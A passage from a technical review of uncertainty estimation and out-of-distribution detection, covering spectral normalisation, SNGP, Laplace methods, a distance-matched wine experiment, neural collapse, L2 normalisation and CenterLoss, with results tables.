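OOD detection is an indirect test, because it doesn't show how uncertain a model should be about each input. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built regression problems for which they could compute the correct uncertainty. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, and generated the target values by drawing a random function from a known distribution and adding noise. They could then work out which functions remained plausible given the training examples.

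For an input x, let m(x) and s²(x) be the mean and variance of the plausible functions, and let ŷ(x) be the model's prediction. The target is the posterior excess risk,

s²(x) + (ŷ(x) − m(x))².

If m = 2, s = 0.5 and the model predicts 3, the risk is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The risk includes the lack of data and the model's error, but not the noise, which more data could not remove. Wizgall and colleagues ranked the inputs by this risk and by the model's uncertainty estimate, and measured the quality of the estimate by the correlation ρ between the two rankings.

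A regression version of SNGP reached a ρ of 0.65, one of the best results among 17 methods. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but has no spectral normalisation, reached 0.38. The two methods also differ in their output layers, so Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalisation separately in eight other methods. They tuned the bound c between 0.5 and 3. As a control, they trained the same networks with strong weight decay, an ordinary regulariser that shrinks all weights.

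They also measured distance preservation directly, by computing the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances for the closest quarter of all input pairs. Because this measure depends only on order, a network that shrinks every distance to a thousandth of its size still gets a perfect score. A high score therefore doesn't imply a useful Lipschitz bound.

The table gives changes relative to the plain network. In the last column, a value below 1 means that spectral normalisation reduced the prediction error.

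| Method | Preservation, spectral normalisation | ρ, spectral normalisation | ρ, weight decay | Error ratio, spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.172 | +0.103 | +0.049 | 0.48 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.046 | 0.38 |
| Error prediction | +0.345 | +0.108 | +0.020 | 0.44 |
| Evidential network | +0.184 | +0.109 | +0.023 | 0.48 |
| SWAG | +0.237 | −0.080 | −0.016 | 0.62 |
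| Dropout | +0.244 | −0.006 | −0.020 | 0.83 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.179 | +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.78 |
| Bagging | +0.150 | −0.026 | −0.035 | 0.75 |

Spectral normalisation improved distance preservation in all eight methods, while weight decay left it almost unchanged. The first part of the explanation therefore holds in these experiments.

Better distance preservation improved the uncertainty estimates of only four of the eight methods, all of which compute uncertainty from the features of a single network. The two Laplace methods, for example, treat the weights of the last layer as random and compute how much the prediction varies. The other four methods measure disagreement between several networks, or between several versions of one network. Spectral normalisation did not help them, and it made SWAG, which samples weights from the last part of training, clearly worse.

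The gains could still come from better predictions, because spectral normalisation cut the error of the first four methods by more than half. Wizgall and colleagues therefore ran a regression that accounted for changes in both distance preservation and accuracy. For its target they used only the variance s², which doesn't depend on the model's error. In the two Laplace methods, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance preservation went with improvements of 0.40 and 0.51 standard deviations in the uncertainty estimates. Accuracy had a smaller effect, and spectral normalisation had no effect beyond those of preservation and accuracy. For error prediction and the evidential network, preservation didn't explain the gains.

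The Laplace results are the best direct evidence that distance preservation can improve uncertainty estimates. The effect also grows with depth, as one would expect if small distortions compound over layers. Deeper plain networks preserved distances less well, and spectral normalisation restored more of the lost preservation in them, although the deepest had only four residual blocks. But the regression can't prove causation, because other properties of the features may have changed along with preservation.

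The setting also suits the theory unusually well. The tables have 4 to 21 input columns, and the networks expand these to at least 32 features, so they don't lose dimensions as image classifiers do. Wizgall and colleagues standardised the inputs, which makes Euclidean distance more meaningful than it is between the pixels of two photographs. Postels and colleagues suspected that the constraint failed on images because of its reliance on pixel distance. A result on tables therefore can't show whether distance preservation explains the gains on CIFAR-10.

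### Wine at equal distances

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the models on white wine, described by 11 chemical measurements, and used each model's uncertainty to separate red wine from unseen white wine. The red wines lay far from the training data, so distance alone separated the two almost perfectly. The researchers also tested what happens when distance no longer distinguishes them.

They then sorted the wines into 20 bins by Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. This distance accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. From each bin they kept equal numbers of red and white wines, about 134 of each in total. The table gives AUROC before and after this matching.

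| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to ten nearest training wines | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Last-layer Laplace with spectral normalisation | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on red and white labels | 0.997 | 0.954 |

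SNGP's AUROC fell from 0.976 on the full set to 0.547, close to chance, on the matched red wines, so its success on the full set came almost entirely from distance. A distance-aware model should behave this way, but the result also shows a limit of distance awareness. The matched red wines differ from white wine in their combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide together with high acidity, and SNGP hardly responds to these combinations.

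The classifier's 0.954 shows that the wines remain easy to tell apart, but it isn't a fair target for an uncertainty estimate. When the generating function came from a Gaussian process, even the true variance s² separated the matched wines with an AUROC of only 0.643. This variance was 1.36 times as high on red wine as on white. The ensemble's uncertainty rose by a similar factor, 1.49, while SNGP's fell to 0.85 of its value on white wine. SNGP therefore missed a rise in uncertainty that an estimate could have captured.

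Among the white wines, however, SNGP's correlation with the true variance was 0.76 with distance held fixed, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. A method can therefore estimate uncertainty well on familiar data but be poor at detecting a particular kind of unfamiliar input. Wizgall and colleagues warn that this test covers a single shift and uses a small matched set. The matching also equalised only the distance from the centre, so small differences in distance to individual training wines remained.

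### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Image classifiers tend to move away from distance preservation late in training. Papyan and colleagues found that training with cross-entropy leads to neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class converge to one point. The points for the different classes end up equally far from their common centre, at equal angles that are as wide as possible. These angles are 120 degrees with three classes and about 96 degrees with ten.

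Neural collapse concerns familiar images, whereas feature collapse is harmful because it gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones. Suppose a network trained on dogs and cats maps every dog to (1, 0), every cat to (−1, 0) and every house number to (0, 1). Neural collapse is complete, but the house numbers are easy to detect. A network that spreads dogs and cats over two wide clusters but maps house numbers into the cat cluster has feature collapse without neural collapse.

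Features can also collapse in other ways. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports dimensional collapse, where features vary in only a few directions, in networks trained with normalised logits. It also reports origin collapse, where unfamiliar images have features close to zero, even in networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied neural collapse in DDU, which detects unfamiliar images by the density of their features. They applied L2 normalisation during training, dividing each feature vector by its length. The normalised network was more collapsed after 60 epochs than an unnormalised one was after 350. Its detection and accuracy were as good as the original DDU's or better, and its worst results across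 different random starts were substantially better.

Haas and colleagues found a strong correlation between neural collapse and out-of-distribution detection, although too much collapse could make detection slightly worse. They don't regard neural collapse as the only mechanism. When they trained networks directly on a measure of collapse, detection changed differently than it did under cross-entropy.

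### Does neural collapse contradict distance preservation?

Complete neural collapse is incompatible with a bi-Lipschitz feature extractor, because the lower Lipschitz factor is zero if two different photographs of dogs have identical features. The results of Haas and colleagues therefore contradict the strong form of the explanation, in which features must preserve distances between all inputs.

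Neural collapse doesn't contradict the weaker requirement that unfamiliar inputs stay away from familiar ones. Suppose a class's features have a standard deviation of 1 and an unfamiliar image lies at distance 3 from the class's centre. If the class shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.1 and the unfamiliar image stays in place, the image is now 30 standard deviations away and much easier to detect. If the image moves to a distance of 0.1, it is only one standard deviation away and looks familiar. Neural collapse therefore helps detection when familiar images contract more than unfamiliar ones.

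This also makes the findings of Haas and of Wizgall easier to reconcile. Regression requires different predictions, and often different uncertainties, for two familiar inputs, so losing the distance between them is harmful. A classifier that only has to recognise unfamiliar images can lose the distances within each class without harm.

In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that neural collapse discards information about individual images, which should make detection harder. They now attribute the benefit of L2 normalisation to its partly exempting the length of the features from collapse. The classifier uses only the direction of the normalised features, so each training step moves a feature vector at right angles to itself and makes it slightly longer. For example, a step of 0.1 from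 a vector of length 1 gives a length of about 1.005. The length then reflects how much training has moved the features, and familiar images get longer vectors.

Haas and colleagues removed the normalisation at test time and used the length of the feature vector alone as the score. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs had an AUROC of 0.974 on SVHN and 0.887 on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 and 0.913 for DDU with a larger, spectrally normalised network. Evidently, a network doesn't need a Lipschitz constraint to detect out-of-distribution inputs this well. The two papers by Haas and colleagues emphasise opposite effects of the same technique, but they are compatible if the feature directions collapse while the lengths still vary.

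*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) independently supports the link between neural collapse and detection. It reports that stronger collapse in a layer improves OOD detection but makes the features generalise less well to new data, and concludes that a single set of features can't do both well. Distance preservation may therefore be more useful for generalisation than for detection, which is almost the reverse of the original motivation.

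### CenterLoss

CenterLoss penalises the squared distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that adding it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 made OOD detection worse, although accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%. The average AUROC over three OOD datasets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. AUROC fell on all three datasets, with the largest drop on SVHN, from 0.937 to 0.916. The link found by Haas and colleagues suggests that CenterLoss should instead help detection, because it makes classes compact, as neural collapse does.

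The evidence is weak, because Ray trained each version only once for this comparison. The difference of 0.012 could be chance, since the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.0085 over five runs. The detector's results also depend on more than the features. It combines a Mahalanobis distance with two other scores in a small network that Ray trained on random noise and on other SVHN images. Two of the three test datasets therefore contain the kinds of unfamiliar input that the detector was trained to recognise.

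Even if the effect is real, it needn't conflict with the benefit of neural collapse. CenterLoss pulls each class together but doesn't push the classes apart, and dividing all features by ten lowers the penalty a hundredfold without making any class more distinct. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance uses. Testing these explanations would require measuring how much the features of familiar and unfamiliar images each contract under CenterLoss and under L2 normalisation.
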